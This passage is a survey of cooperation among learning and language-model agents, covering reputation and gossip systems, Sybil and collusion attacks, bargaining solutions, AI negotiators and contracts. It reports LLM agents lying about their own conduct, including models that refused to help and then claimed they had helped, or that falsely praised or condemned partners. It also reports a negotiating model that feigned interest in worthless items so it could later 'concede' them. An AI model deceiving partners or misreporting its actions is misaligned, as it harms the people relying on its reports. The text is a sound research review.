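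When each pair could meet only once per episode, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the reference. It still gave according to reputation, but it gave everyone the same rating, because a partner it had made more generous could no longer repay it directly. Judging strangers well is a public good in these conditions, and a selfish learner has little reason to do it. Because they included only one learner, the experiments do not show whether several would come to interpret ratings the same way.

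### What the judge has to know

Judges also need to know what situation the agents were in. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained ten agents in two-player public-goods games where each player has four coins. The game multiplies the pot by f. Contributing is a social dilemma when f is between 1 and 2, is in each player's own interest when f is above 2, and makes the pair poorer when f is below 1. The agents received the value of f with random noise of standard deviation 2. A central judge had access to the true f and applied stern judging, but left reputations unchanged when f was below 1.

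At f = 1.5, agents that saw f exactly cooperated 78% of the time even without reputations. Noise cut this to 16%, and adding reputations raised it to 33%. At f = 3.5, agents cooperated 98% of the time without noise or reputations, 40% with noise, and 65% with both. Reputation recovered part of the lost cooperation, but the judge had information that the players lacked. When f is 1.5, the noise makes it look smaller than 1 about 40% of the time. An agent that refuses a good partner because of this gets a bad reputation for misreading the game. Agents that judged one another from similarly noisy views would often disagree about whether the refusal deserved it.

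## Gossip, false reports and new identities

When a defection goes on a public scoreboard, every later partner can see it. Without a scoreboard, only the victim knows at first, and others learn of it through gossip, when agents pass on their assessments to those who did not see what happened.

Suppose one of 20 agents refuses to help in the donation game with c = 1 and b = 5, and any partner that knows about it refuses to help in return. If the victim tells one other agent, two of the 19 possible partners know. The defector then loses an average of 0.53 at its next meeting, less than the 1 it saved by refusing. If the victim tells three others, the average loss rises to 1.05, and a very patient agent does slightly better by helping. News that arrives after the next meeting doesn't change these losses.

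Agents can also hold different opinions of the same agent, and disagreement can spread. Suppose all agents help partners they consider good and refuse the rest, and judge one another by stern judging. If A refuses C, B approves only if B also considers C bad. If A helps C, B approves only if B also considers C good. B therefore approves of A only when the two agree about C. If a share g of all opinions are good and agents form them independently, the share after the next round of judgements is

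$$g' = g^2 + (1-g)^2$$

The share falls from 98% to 96%, 92%, 86%, 76%, 64%, 54% and then 50%. At 50%, B is as likely to approve of A for refusing as for helping, so agents no longer gain by helping.

Simple standing is more forgiving because an agent gets a bad reputation only for refusing to help a good partner, but it works poorly when agents disagree about who is good. If A considers C bad and nearly everyone else considers C good, A gets a bad reputation for refusing C. Refusing saves A 1 but loses it nearly 5 at the next meeting, so A does better by helping everyone, which leaves defectors unpunished, as under image scoring. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) cites a proof by Yohsuke Murase and Christian Hilbe that no cooperative judging rule is evolutionarily stable when opinions are statistically independent. Gossip can help by bringing opinions closer together.

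### Gossip over a changing network

COOPER's gossip module learned how to combine scores over a fixed network. In Wu's experiments, the network changes at every step, but the rules for judging and gossiping are fixed, and the agents learn only how to act.

Each step begins with private assessment. If agent i sees agent j do something good or bad, it records a signal σ of 1 or −1 and updates its earlier opinion o to

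$$\omega_{ij} = \alpha\, o_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_{ij}$$

If agent i sees nothing relevant, its opinion of j stays the same. Agent i then averages its opinion of j with those of all agents within a distance ρ, except j. Morris DeGroot proposed this model of opinion change in 1974. With ρ = 0 opinions stay private, and with ρ = ∞ everyone shares them.

Suppose α is 0.8 and an agent with an opinion of 0.5 sees a defection. Its opinion drops to 0.2. If it then gossips with two neighbours that saw nothing and hold opinions of 0.5 and 0.8, averaging brings all three to 0.5. This lowers the second neighbour's opinion, but it also returns the witness's opinion to its level before the defection.

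Opinions affect learning through a reputation score. Whenever someone has new evidence about j, the system averages all the other agents' opinions of j. The mean of the most recent averages is j's reputation E, between −1 and 1, and j learns from

$$r = r_{\text{game}} + E$$

Wu first used a Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 agents. Each round, the system randomly split them into three tables of five, and each agent chose one action to play against all its tablemates. Two cooperators each scored 2 and two defectors each scored 1. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other scored 0. Each agent approved of tablemates who cooperated, condemned those who defected when it cooperated, and did not judge mutual defection. Before acting, each agent saw its own reputation and its opinions of its tablemates. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while agents without them learned to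 defect.

How far gossip travelled made little difference, probably because the reward formula already favours cooperation. If a share x of the other agents cooperate, a cooperator averages 2x from the game and a defector 2x + 1. A steady cooperator's reputation approaches 1, while a steady defector's approaches −x or lower, because at least the cooperators condemn it. Adding reputation gives the cooperator 2x + 1 and the defector at most x + 1. Cooperating is therefore better as long as any other agent cooperates, even if nobody punishes defectors.

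The second game was Harvest, in which ten agents could each see only their surroundings and could temporarily remove others with a beam. Here the network depended on where the agents moved. An agent lost approval for eating one of the last two apples in an observer's view, and gained approval for standing next to such an apple without eating it. It also lost approval for firing at an agent in good standing, or for being in view when no apples were left.

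Without reputations, agents collected about 50 apples each per episode. With reputations, they collected more than 110, even when they did not gossip. Wider gossip increased the harvest somewhat, spread it over more of the episode and made results more consistent between runs. When everyone shared opinions, agents aimed the beam most accurately at those with bad reputations, but rewards were less equal. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad reputation throughout the population is repeatedly removed and has little chance to recover. Gossip within a distance of 5 kept most of the benefits without this loss of equality.

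These experiments keep part of the scoreboard, because the reputation that enters an agent's reward is an average over the whole population at every setting of ρ, including the one without gossip. In Harvest, a perfect reputation adds 1 to the reward per step, or 1,000 over an episode, compared with about 110 from apples.

### Gossip between language-model agents

Language-model agents can gossip in ordinary sentences. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a system called RepuNet in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). They are a different group from the Ren and colleagues who developed LR2.

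After each encounter, a RepuNet agent writes a short description of its partner and a score between −1 and 1. It also updates a description of its own reputation. It then decides whether to gossip and, if so, picks one listener. The listener rates the story's credibility on a five-point scale, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip it found unreliable. Agents also decide whom they want to meet again, so a defector can lose partners.

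Groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini played three games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary programme to save energy, and an investment game in which a trustee could keep more than it had promised. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the instructions described half the agents as self-interested and half as altruistic. The table shows how often agents cooperated, averaged over the last five rounds of five runs.

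| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points once agents rated their own partners. Agents in a group of 20 that meets repeatedly can learn a lot first-hand. Gossip was also a poor source of warnings, since about 90% of it in the energy game was positive. The large effect of reputations is hard to interpret, because agents with reputations also had to keep describing how others saw them. A language model may behave better after such a prompt even if nobody would punish it. Cooperation was similarly high with two other models, Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests the result does not depend on one model.

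In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made gossip much more important by telling every agent to care only about its own long-run payoff and never pairing the same two agents twice. Nine agents played a donation game in which a donor could give up 1 unit so that the recipient gained 5. After each encounter, the recipient chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a message about the donor. All messages went into a permanent log that everyone could read. The log is more like a page of customer reviews than word of mouth, since news reaches everyone at once, but the messages can be false.

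The instructions described the game as endless, although the experimenters stopped it after 36 encounters. In two other versions, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 instead of a message. The table shows the share of donors that helped.

| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% |
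| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% |

Much of the advantage of written gossip is that praise and criticism already have meanings the agents share. Averaged over the models, cooperation was 86% with written gossip, 77% with digits that had an agreed meaning, and 43% with digits that had no agreed meaning.

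Some models responded to incentives more than others. If agents know which round is last, they have nothing to lose by defecting in it, so they have nothing to lose in the round before, and so on back to the first. When Zhu and colleagues announced the length of the game, the four models they class as reasoning models helped at most 2% of the time, even with gossip, while GPT-4o mini still helped 96% of the time. In the endless game, cooperation theoretically requires a discount factor of at least 0.2. DeepSeek with reasoning never helped at 0.1, helped 80% of the time at 0.5, and always helped at 0.99. GPT-4o mini always helped even at 0.1, so its cooperation is weak evidence that gossip changed its incentives.

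Zhu and colleagues prove that honest gossip and cooperation can form an equilibrium. In their proof, a recipient's report doesn't affect the recipient's later payoff, so the recipient gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. Like other cheap talk, the report stops being reliable once the sender can gain from lying.

### Abandoning a bad name

An agent that can change its name can escape even accurate gossip. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the early internet, where a new identity took a few keystrokes. In their model, players are randomly matched to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and some leave and others join in every period. Everyone can see the history of every name, but they can't tell a newcomer from an existing player who has taken a new name.

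In the two-sided game with payoffs of 5 and 1, an agent earns 4 a round when everyone cooperates. If it defects, it earns 5 but gets a bad reputation. If others trust newcomers, it can change its name after each defection and earn 5 every round.

Distrust of newcomers removes this advantage. Suppose established agents refuse to help a newcomer at its first meeting, but the newcomer must still help to earn a good reputation. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". The newcomer gets −1 in that round instead of 4, so an agent that defects and changes its name gains 1 and then loses 5.

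Honest newcomers lose the same 5, because nobody can tell them apart from returning defectors. The established partner saves 1, so the group loses 4 for each newcomer, as much as an agent earns in a round of full cooperation. If a tenth of the agents are new in each round, the group loses about a tenth of its welfare, ignoring meetings between two newcomers. Milder distrust can be enough, because a newcomer's average loss only has to exceed the gain of 1 from defecting. If agents are very patient, refusing newcomers slightly more than one time in five would deter defectors, and the group would lose about 0.8 per newcomer.

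Groups could in principle avoid even this loss by distrusting newcomers only after an established player has misbehaved. But then a single mistake or malicious act leads the group to distrust every newcomer who arrives next. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than paying dues.

They also considered two changes to the system. The first is an entry fee for each new name. In the example, any fee above 1 would make it unprofitable to defect and rejoin. The money isn't wasted, since someone receives it, but the fee keeps out people who would gain little from joining. The second is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An authority gives each person only one name for each community, so people cannot start again after misbehaving, and uses encryption so that the name does not reveal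 who they are. For software agents, the authority would have to issue these names to owners, because anyone can copy a program.

### Invented identities and coordinated lies

An agent can also use several names at once, which John Douceur called a Sybil attack in 2002. Suppose nine honest agents each rate a defector −1, and its reputation is the average of its ratings. If the defector creates ten false identities that each rate it 1, its reputation rises from −1 to about 0.05. Requiring dues from newcomers is a weaker defence here, because the false identities can build good reputations by helping one another.

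Douceur argued that, under realistic conditions, a system without a central authority to certify identities cannot prevent one party from posing as many. The usual defences are therefore to have an authority check identities or to make each identity hard to obtain. Ford and Strauss propose "pseudonym parties", events that people attend in person to receive one online pseudonym each. They note that disposable accounts also let people vote more than once in online ballots, so voting needs the same protection.

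Agents can produce false ratings without fake identities through collusive praise, rating one another highly whatever they have done. A platform can make this costly by accepting ratings only after a real transaction and charging a fee for each one. It can also give more weight to reports from reputable agents, but colluders can then raise one another's influence. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar and colleagues designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, limits this by starting from a few participants that the designers already trust.

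Slander lowers the reputation of an honest agent, perhaps a competitor. In Wu's version of Harvest, a slanderer could gain by damaging a neighbour's reputation, since firing at agents with bad reputations goes unpunished and leaves more apples for everyone else. Platforms can limit slander by accepting reports only from agents that have dealt with the accused and giving less weight to reporters who often contradict other witnesses. Witnesses may also stay silent out of fear. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because they feared getting it in return. A platform can reduce this fear by hiding both parties' ratings until both have submitted them.

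### Attacks on learning agents

Wu assumes that agents report their opinions truthfully and leaves strategic lying to later work. COOPER agents also pass on the scores they actually hold. RepuNet's listeners assess whether gossip is credible, but Ren and colleagues did not test them against agents instructed to lie.

Zhu and colleagues examined several kinds of dishonesty, some of which occurred without prompting. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused to help, and in another, Qwen3-235B condemned a donor that had helped. In a separate test, the researchers added two agents that always defected, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two attackers. They could compare the false praise with their own experience and with the attackers' other reviews. However, two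 liars are easily outnumbered, and the attackers could not add false identities to increase their numbers.

When donors could also post reports about themselves, average cooperation fell from 86% to 58%, although recipients continued to post their own reviews. Llama 4 Maverick dropped from 94% to 15%, Kimi K2 from 73% to 22%, and Qwen3-235B from 69% to zero. These models often refused to help and then claimed to have helped. In one example, Qwen3-235B expected the recipient to contradict it but reasoned that later agents might not know whom to believe. DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini remained cooperative and almost always reported truthfully. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their system is robust to such lies, which is true for some models but not for Llama, Kimi or Qwen.

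None of these gossip experiments lets an agent change its name or create a second one. The designs by Wu and by Zhu and colleagues would be vulnerable if agents could do so. In Wu's system, opinions start at 0, which counts as good standing in Harvest, so an agent with a reputation of −1 would gain by taking a new name. The strategy in Zhu and colleagues' proof helps anyone without a reported defection, including a defector with a new name. Designers could make agents distrust newcomers, but learners may then struggle to begin cooperating. COOPER agents, for instance, cooperated less when they started with the worst opinions of one another than with neutral ones.

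## Bargaining over how to divide a gain

A good reputation brings an agent partners, but they still have to decide how to share what they gain. Suppose two agents can rent a computer together for 20 hours. Each hour is worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.5 to agent 2. If they can't agree on how to split the time, they lose the booking and both get 0. Any schedule that gives both of them time is better for both than no schedule, but giving one agent more time leaves less for the other.

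Economists call this a bargaining problem. It consists of the feasible agreements, here all the ways to share out the 20 hours, and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. If u₁ and u₂ are the agents' rewards, every agreement that uses the whole booking satisfies

$$u_1 + 2u_2 = 20$$

and the disagreement point is (0, 0). An agreement is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other agreement would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Every point on this line is efficient, so efficiency cannot settle which one to choose. The agents also need a protocol, which says who can make offers, in what order and until when.

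### Offers, deadlines and patience

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed a protocol in which two agents take turns proposing how to split a pie. Each refusal delays agreement by a round, which multiplies its value by the discount factor γ. Suppose the agent whose turn it is can secure a share x. A responder that refuses will be the proposer in the next round, and x in the next round is worth γx now. The proposer therefore has to offer γx and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − γx, which gives

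$$x = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}$$

The first proposer gets 67% of the pie when both agents have γ = 0.5 but only 53% when both have γ = 0.9. If the agents differ in patience, the more patient one does better. An agent with γ = 0.9 facing one with γ = 0.8 gets 71% if it proposes first and 64% if it proposes second.

When the deadline is known, whoever proposes last has the bargaining power, so Cao and colleagues drew the number of turns at random. With two rounds and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the second proposer could take the whole pie, which would still be worth 0.9 of its original value. The first proposer therefore has to offer 0.9 in the first round.

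### Three ways to share 20 hours

A bargaining solution is a principle for choosing one agreement from all those that leave both parties better off. Three common principles lead to very different schedules for the computer.

| Principle | Hours for agents 1 and 2 | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 20 and 0 | 20, 0 | 20 |
| Nash solution | 10 and 10 | 10, 5 | 15 |
| Equal gains | 6.67 and 13.33 | 6.67, 6.67 | 13.33 |

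Maximising the total gain gives every hour to the agent that gets more out of it, which leaves agent 2 no better off than without a deal. Equalising the gains gives most of the time to the agent that gets less out of it. The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point. This product is 50 at the Nash solution, (10, 5), 44 at equal gains and 0 at the largest total. Rubinstein's protocol gives a division close to the Nash solution when the agents are equally patient and γ is near 1.

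The Nash solution also does not depend on the units of reward. This is an advantage for learning agents because their designers choose the units. If agent 2's designer multiplied all its rewards by ten, an hour would be worth 5 to it. Maximizing the total reward would then give all 20 hours to agent 2, and equalizing the gains would raise agent 1's share from 6.67 hours to 16.67. The Nash solution would still give each agent ten hours.

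An agent can also get a larger share by having a better alternative to a deal. If agent 2 could earn 2 on its own, the Nash solution would move from (10, 5) to (8, 6), and the equal-gains solution would move to (5.33, 7.33), even though the 20 hours would be worth no more than before.

### Learning to haggle in English

Real negotiators rarely know each other's values. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to bargain in English with partners whose values they could not see. Two negotiators divide a total of five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole collection is worth 10 to each of them, but they value the items differently. They chat until one signals a deal, and then each separately records who gets what. Both score 0 if their records differ or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

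Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 such conversations between people and trained a network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they tried two improvements. The first was reinforcement learning, in which a copy of the network negotiated with the original and learned from its own score. They kept the original fixed because when both learned, their language drifted away from English. The second was planning, in which the network drafted ten messages before each turn, simulated five continuations of the conversation after each, and sent the message with the highest average score.

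The table gives the model's average score, then its partner's, and the share of conversations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Against the imitator | Deals | Against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 to 5.5 | 88% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 77% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 90% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67% |
| With planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 93% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57% |

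The strongest bargainer took nearly twice as much as the imitator when the two bargained with each other. It also outscored people, but only because they scored lower against it than against the imitator. Its own average against people was 4.6, no better than the imitator's 4.7, and the two sides together earned 8.8 instead of 10.5. It tended to repeat the same demand in new words, and many people preferred to walk away with nothing. The imitator hardly ever walked away, so the model had little chance to learn in training that repeating a demand could lose it the deal.

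Lewis and colleagues also found many conversations in which the model showed interest in items that were worthless to it so that it could later "concede" them. In one, only the hats had any value for the model. It first asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the books as well, and scored the maximum 10 points while the person scored 6. Nobody had programmed this tactic. The researchers give examples but don't report how often it occurred, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the scores.

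### Learning when to wait

*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) studies bargaining through offers alone, without language. Two agents divide three resources, which are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the learner but 3, 2 and 1 to its opponent. Splitting each resource in half gives both agents 3. If each takes all of its favourite and they share the middle one equally, both get 4, which is the Nash solution. The learner uses one network to decide whether to accept an offer and another to make offers. If there is no deal by round 20, the learner gets −1.

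Some opponents conceded on a fixed timetable, whatever the learner did. Against an opponent that concedes at a steady rate, the learner's best possible reward at round t is proportional to

$$t\,\gamma^{t}$$

With γ = 0.9, this is highest after about nine and a half rounds. The learner found the pattern and waited, but it tended to accept a little too early when the best moment was close to the deadline, because waiting one round too long greatly reduced its payoff. Without discounting, its best version averaged about 5 out of 6 against an opponent that conceded steadily.

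Opponents that responded to the learner's behaviour were harder to exploit. One estimated the learner's values from its offers and matched the size of its concessions. The learner learned to settle with this opponent near (4, 4) within four moves. Another opponent also matched concessions but did not account for the learner's values, and the learner exploited it.

Chang then trained a proposer and a responder together. At first, the responder accepted anything and the proposer kept most of the value. After about 1,600 rounds, the responder began refusing until the deadline, so both lost 1, and the proposer started making fairer offers. Chang calls this a non-credible threat, because within a single negotiation the responder would always do better by accepting. Over many negotiations, however, each refusal teaches the proposer that low offers are unprofitable. Chang compares this to evolutionary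 models in which fair offers emerge once agents can learn which offers others have accepted. The comparison is plausible, but a responder that started refusing by accident during exploration would have had the same effect on the proposer.

Chang tested only one set of values for the three resources, but the findings agree with those of Lewis and colleagues on one point, that how much a learner demands depends on whether its training partners ever refuse.

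### Sharing a team's reward

With three or more agents, bargaining also decides who gets left out. Suppose a task pays 12 to any team with a combined strength of at least 4, and agents A, B and C have strengths of 3, 1 and 1. A can complete the task with either B or C, but B and C can't complete it without A.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each agent the average amount it adds when the agents join one at a time in random order. If A joins first, the second agent completes the team and adds 12. If A joins second or third, which happens in two thirds of the orders, A completes the team. A's Shapley value is two thirds of the reward, or 8, and B and C have 2 each. A is three times as strong as B but gets four times as much, because A can replace B but B cannot replace A.

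In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Yoram Bachrach and colleagues trained self-interested agents to form teams and make binding agreements on how to divide the reward. The agents learned only from experience, with no built-in strategy for the particular protocol. They did better than hand-written negotiating programs, and their average shares were broadly consistent with Shapley values. This held both in simple games of offers and in games where agents also moved around a map.

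Such agreement is informative because bargaining doesn't have to lead to the Shapley value. If B and C kept undercutting each other to become A's partner, A could end up with nearly all 12. The Shapley value also describes an average over many games. In any single game, A and one partner can share the whole reward while the third agent gets nothing.

### How trade appears

Agents can also bargain through prices. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) placed learners in a world called Fruit Market, where they could produce, carry, exchange and eat goods. The agents differed in what they could produce and what they liked, so trade could benefit both sides. There was no money, so the price of one good was how much of the other an agent gave for it.

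A learning agent starts without knowing that other agents have goals, that they own something it wants, or that any sequence of actions leads to an exchange, whereas textbook models assume that people know how to trade. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that has already occurred, and an agent acting at random will rarely make a useful trade. Johanson and colleagues therefore varied the rewards, the actions available for bartering, the agents' networks, and whether agents could eat the goods they traded. Each could help trade emerge or prevent it.

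Trade is a Prisoner's Dilemma if agents can only hand over fruit and hope for something in return. The bartering actions prevent cheating because the system swaps the goods at the moment two offers match.

Once the agents traded, changes in supply and demand moved production, consumption and prices in the directions that introductory economics predicts. For example, a good that becomes scarcer should become more expensive. Prices also varied with which goods were plentiful nearby. Some agents then learned to act as merchants, buying a good where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive.

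Competition between sellers can largely determine how a buyer and a seller divide the gain from a trade. Suppose a buyer values an item at 20 and it costs the seller 10. Any price between 10 and 20 benefits both, and the Nash solution is 15. If a second seller offers the item at 12, the buyer can gain 8 by buying there. The first seller then has to charge less than 12, and the Nash solution drops to 11.

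### Agents with different ideas of fairness

The agents in most of these experiments could adapt to each other during training, but agents from different companies might first meet after training. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows that such agents can fail to cooperate even if both sets of designers wanted them to be fair.

Suppose agent 1's designers chose the largest total as their standard and agent 2's chose equal gains. Agent 1 then claims all 20 hours of computer time, and agent 2 claims 13.33. If each agent treats the other's claim as a breach of cooperation and punishes it by blocking the booking, both get 0. If both had followed the same standard, whichever it was, neither would have done worse and at least one would have done better.

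Stastny and colleagues reduce the problem to a small game in which two players repeatedly choose between B and S.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both choosing B gives the largest total, and both choosing S gives the most to the worse-off player. If the players decide between the two by tossing a coin that both can see, they average 3 and 1.5, which has a larger product than either fixed choice. Each of these results can be defended on a reasonable principle. If the payoffs were 3, 2 and 2, 3 instead, a coin toss would give each player 2.5 and satisfy every standard that treats the players alike. Normative disagreement is therefore a problem in asymmetric games.

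A second test used a modified Coin Game. Some coins could be collected only if both players stepped on them together, and these gave one player a larger reward than the other. Each player could also collect certain coins alone. The players' total reward was highest if they always took the joint coins, but under a standard that penalised inequality, the less favoured player could take some coins for itself.

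The agents used a version of tit-for-tat that Lerer and Peysakhovich designed for complex games. Each agent learned how both players should behave under its own standard and how to punish a partner that departed from that behavior. Stastny and colleagues trained the agents separately and then paired them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, these agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together when the separately trained partners shared a standard, and much worse when they did not.

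The table shows the results in the modified Coin Game. A score of 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the two standards, and 0 means complete failure.

| First player accepts | Second player accepts total only | Second player accepts equality only | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

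When the players held different standards, they scored 0.12 with the standards assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. This is probably because each player held the standard that favoured itself in the first case and the one that favoured its partner in the second. In the computer example, if agent 1 believed in equal gains and agent 2 in the largest total, agent 1 would claim 6.67 hours and agent 2 would claim none, so their claims would not conflict.

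The last row and column show the proposed remedy, an agent that accepts more than one standard. It starts with one standard and picks again at random if its partner's behaviour fits another on its list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the worst pairing, making one player flexible in this way raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was.

A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn one's standard. If agent 1 accepts either standard and agent 2 accepts only equal gains, agent 1 gets 6.67 instead of a possible 20. Each designer would therefore like the other side's agent to be the flexible one. But if both designers make their own agents stubborn, the agents again get 0.

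Better training cannot remove this conflict entirely. Suppose there is one equilibrium in which both players choose B and another in which both choose S, and each player insists on the one it prefers. Player 1 can earn at most 2, its payoff when both choose S, because if insisting on B earned it more against a partner playing the S equilibrium, S would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can earn at most 1. Together they earn at most 3, when agreeing would have earned them 4 or 5. An agent that reaches efficient agreements with every kind of partner has to give in to some of them, and other agents can exploit that.

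Stastny and colleagues assume that the agents know each other's rewards. If they don't, an agent can misstate its values as well as insist on a standard. Under equal gains, agent 2 could claim that an hour is worth only 0.25 to it. It would then get 16 hours, which are really worth 8 to it, compared with the 6.67 it would gain by reporting truthfully.

### Language models as negotiators

Microsoft Research built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, to study what would happen if people let language models buy and sell for them. Each agent represents either a customer or a business. A customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, exchanges messages with them, and accepts and pays for one of their proposals.

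The best models came close to the highest possible welfare when the search showed them the right businesses, but results got much worse as the number of options grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. This weakens the customer's bargaining position. In the earlier example, a buyer that never looks at the second seller's offer might pay 15 for something it could have bought for 11.

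*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested models against one another. The seller's agent knew the product's wholesale cost and tried to sell at a profit, while the buyer's agent had a budget and tried to lower the price. Some models got significantly better deals than others, and more capable models generally did better. Weaker agents also made mistakes inconsistent with any bargaining solution, such as exceeding their budget or accepting unreasonable prices.

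Anthropic found a similar gap with real goods. In Project Deal (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, and agreed on 186 deals. In some versions of the market, some employees had a stronger model and the rest had a weaker one. Those with the stronger model got better deals on average. Those with the weaker model generally did not notice that they had done worse, so they would have had no reason to replace it.

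How an agent negotiates depends on its instructions as well as its model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves, but warm agents did better on all the main measures. This fits the results of Lewis and colleagues, whose stubborn model often left its human partners without a deal.

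Training can give a smaller model an advantage over a generally more capable one. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning in several social dilemmas, including one where two agents must talk before dividing coins they value differently. With ordinary training on their own rewards, the models became opportunistic and could exploit even advanced commercial models. The researchers also used a method that accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns. Agents trained this way earned more together and were still hard for greedy partners to exploit.

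Stronger negotiators tend to take more from weaker ones, but bargaining strength depends partly on training. A weaker party that is willing to walk away can also keep a stronger one from gaining much, as people did with Lewis and colleagues' best model.

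## Contracts, mediators and enforceable agreements

Two agents that agree on a division still have to carry it out. Suppose the agents that rented a computer for 20 hours settle on ten hours each, and agent 1 goes first. When its time is up, agent 1 gains 1 for every extra hour it keeps the machine, and agent 2 has nothing left to bargain with. If agent 2 foresees this, the deal is worth nothing to it, even though both would gain if agent 1 kept the agreement.

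The traders in Fruit Market avoided this problem because the system swapped both goods at once. When the parties act at different times, or act without seeing each other's choice, they need some other reason to keep the agreement. A contract provides one by changing the consequences of breaking the agreement, usually through payments that depend on what each agent does.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5 and 1, both agents could sign a contract that requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2.

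| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If its partner cooperates, an agent now gets 3 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If its partner defects, it gets 0 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Cooperation is best in both cases, so neither greed nor fear is a reason to defect. Any payment above 1 would work, because defecting without the contract always gains exactly 1. Signing is also in each agent's own interest, since each expects 4 with the contract and 0 without it, and neither expects to have to pay. Repetition and reputation leave mutual defection as a second equilibrium, but this contract eliminates it once both agents have signed.

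### Contracts that everyone has to accept

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, extend this idea to any Markov game. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract and all the others accept or reject it. A single rejection sends everyone back to the original game. If all accept, the contract stays in force to the end, and agent i's reward in state s after joint action a becomes

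$$R_i(s,a)+\theta_i(s,a), \qquad \sum_i \theta_i(s,a)=0$$

The payments θ sum to zero, so the contract only moves reward between agents. Agents can still take any action. The contract can also include a fee for signing. It takes effect only if every agent accepts, so no agent can refuse to sign and then benefit from a contract among the others.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that such contracts lead to the highest possible social welfare in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one where no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game. This rules out equilibria that rest on threats an agent would not carry out. The theorem has demanding conditions:

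- All agents see the full state of the game.
- Only one agent can propose.
- The available contracts can set a different payment for every combination of state and actions.
- Payments can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. If that is 5 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 50.

The contract does not need to depend on actions if the next state always reveals who departed from the plan.

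The proof depends on how much the proposer can keep. The proposer must leave every other agent with at least what that agent would get without a contract, because otherwise the agent would refuse. It can take everything above that by charging a fee for signing and setting a ruinous fine for any departure from the plan. Since the proposer keeps the whole gain, it does best by proposing the plan with the largest total payoff.

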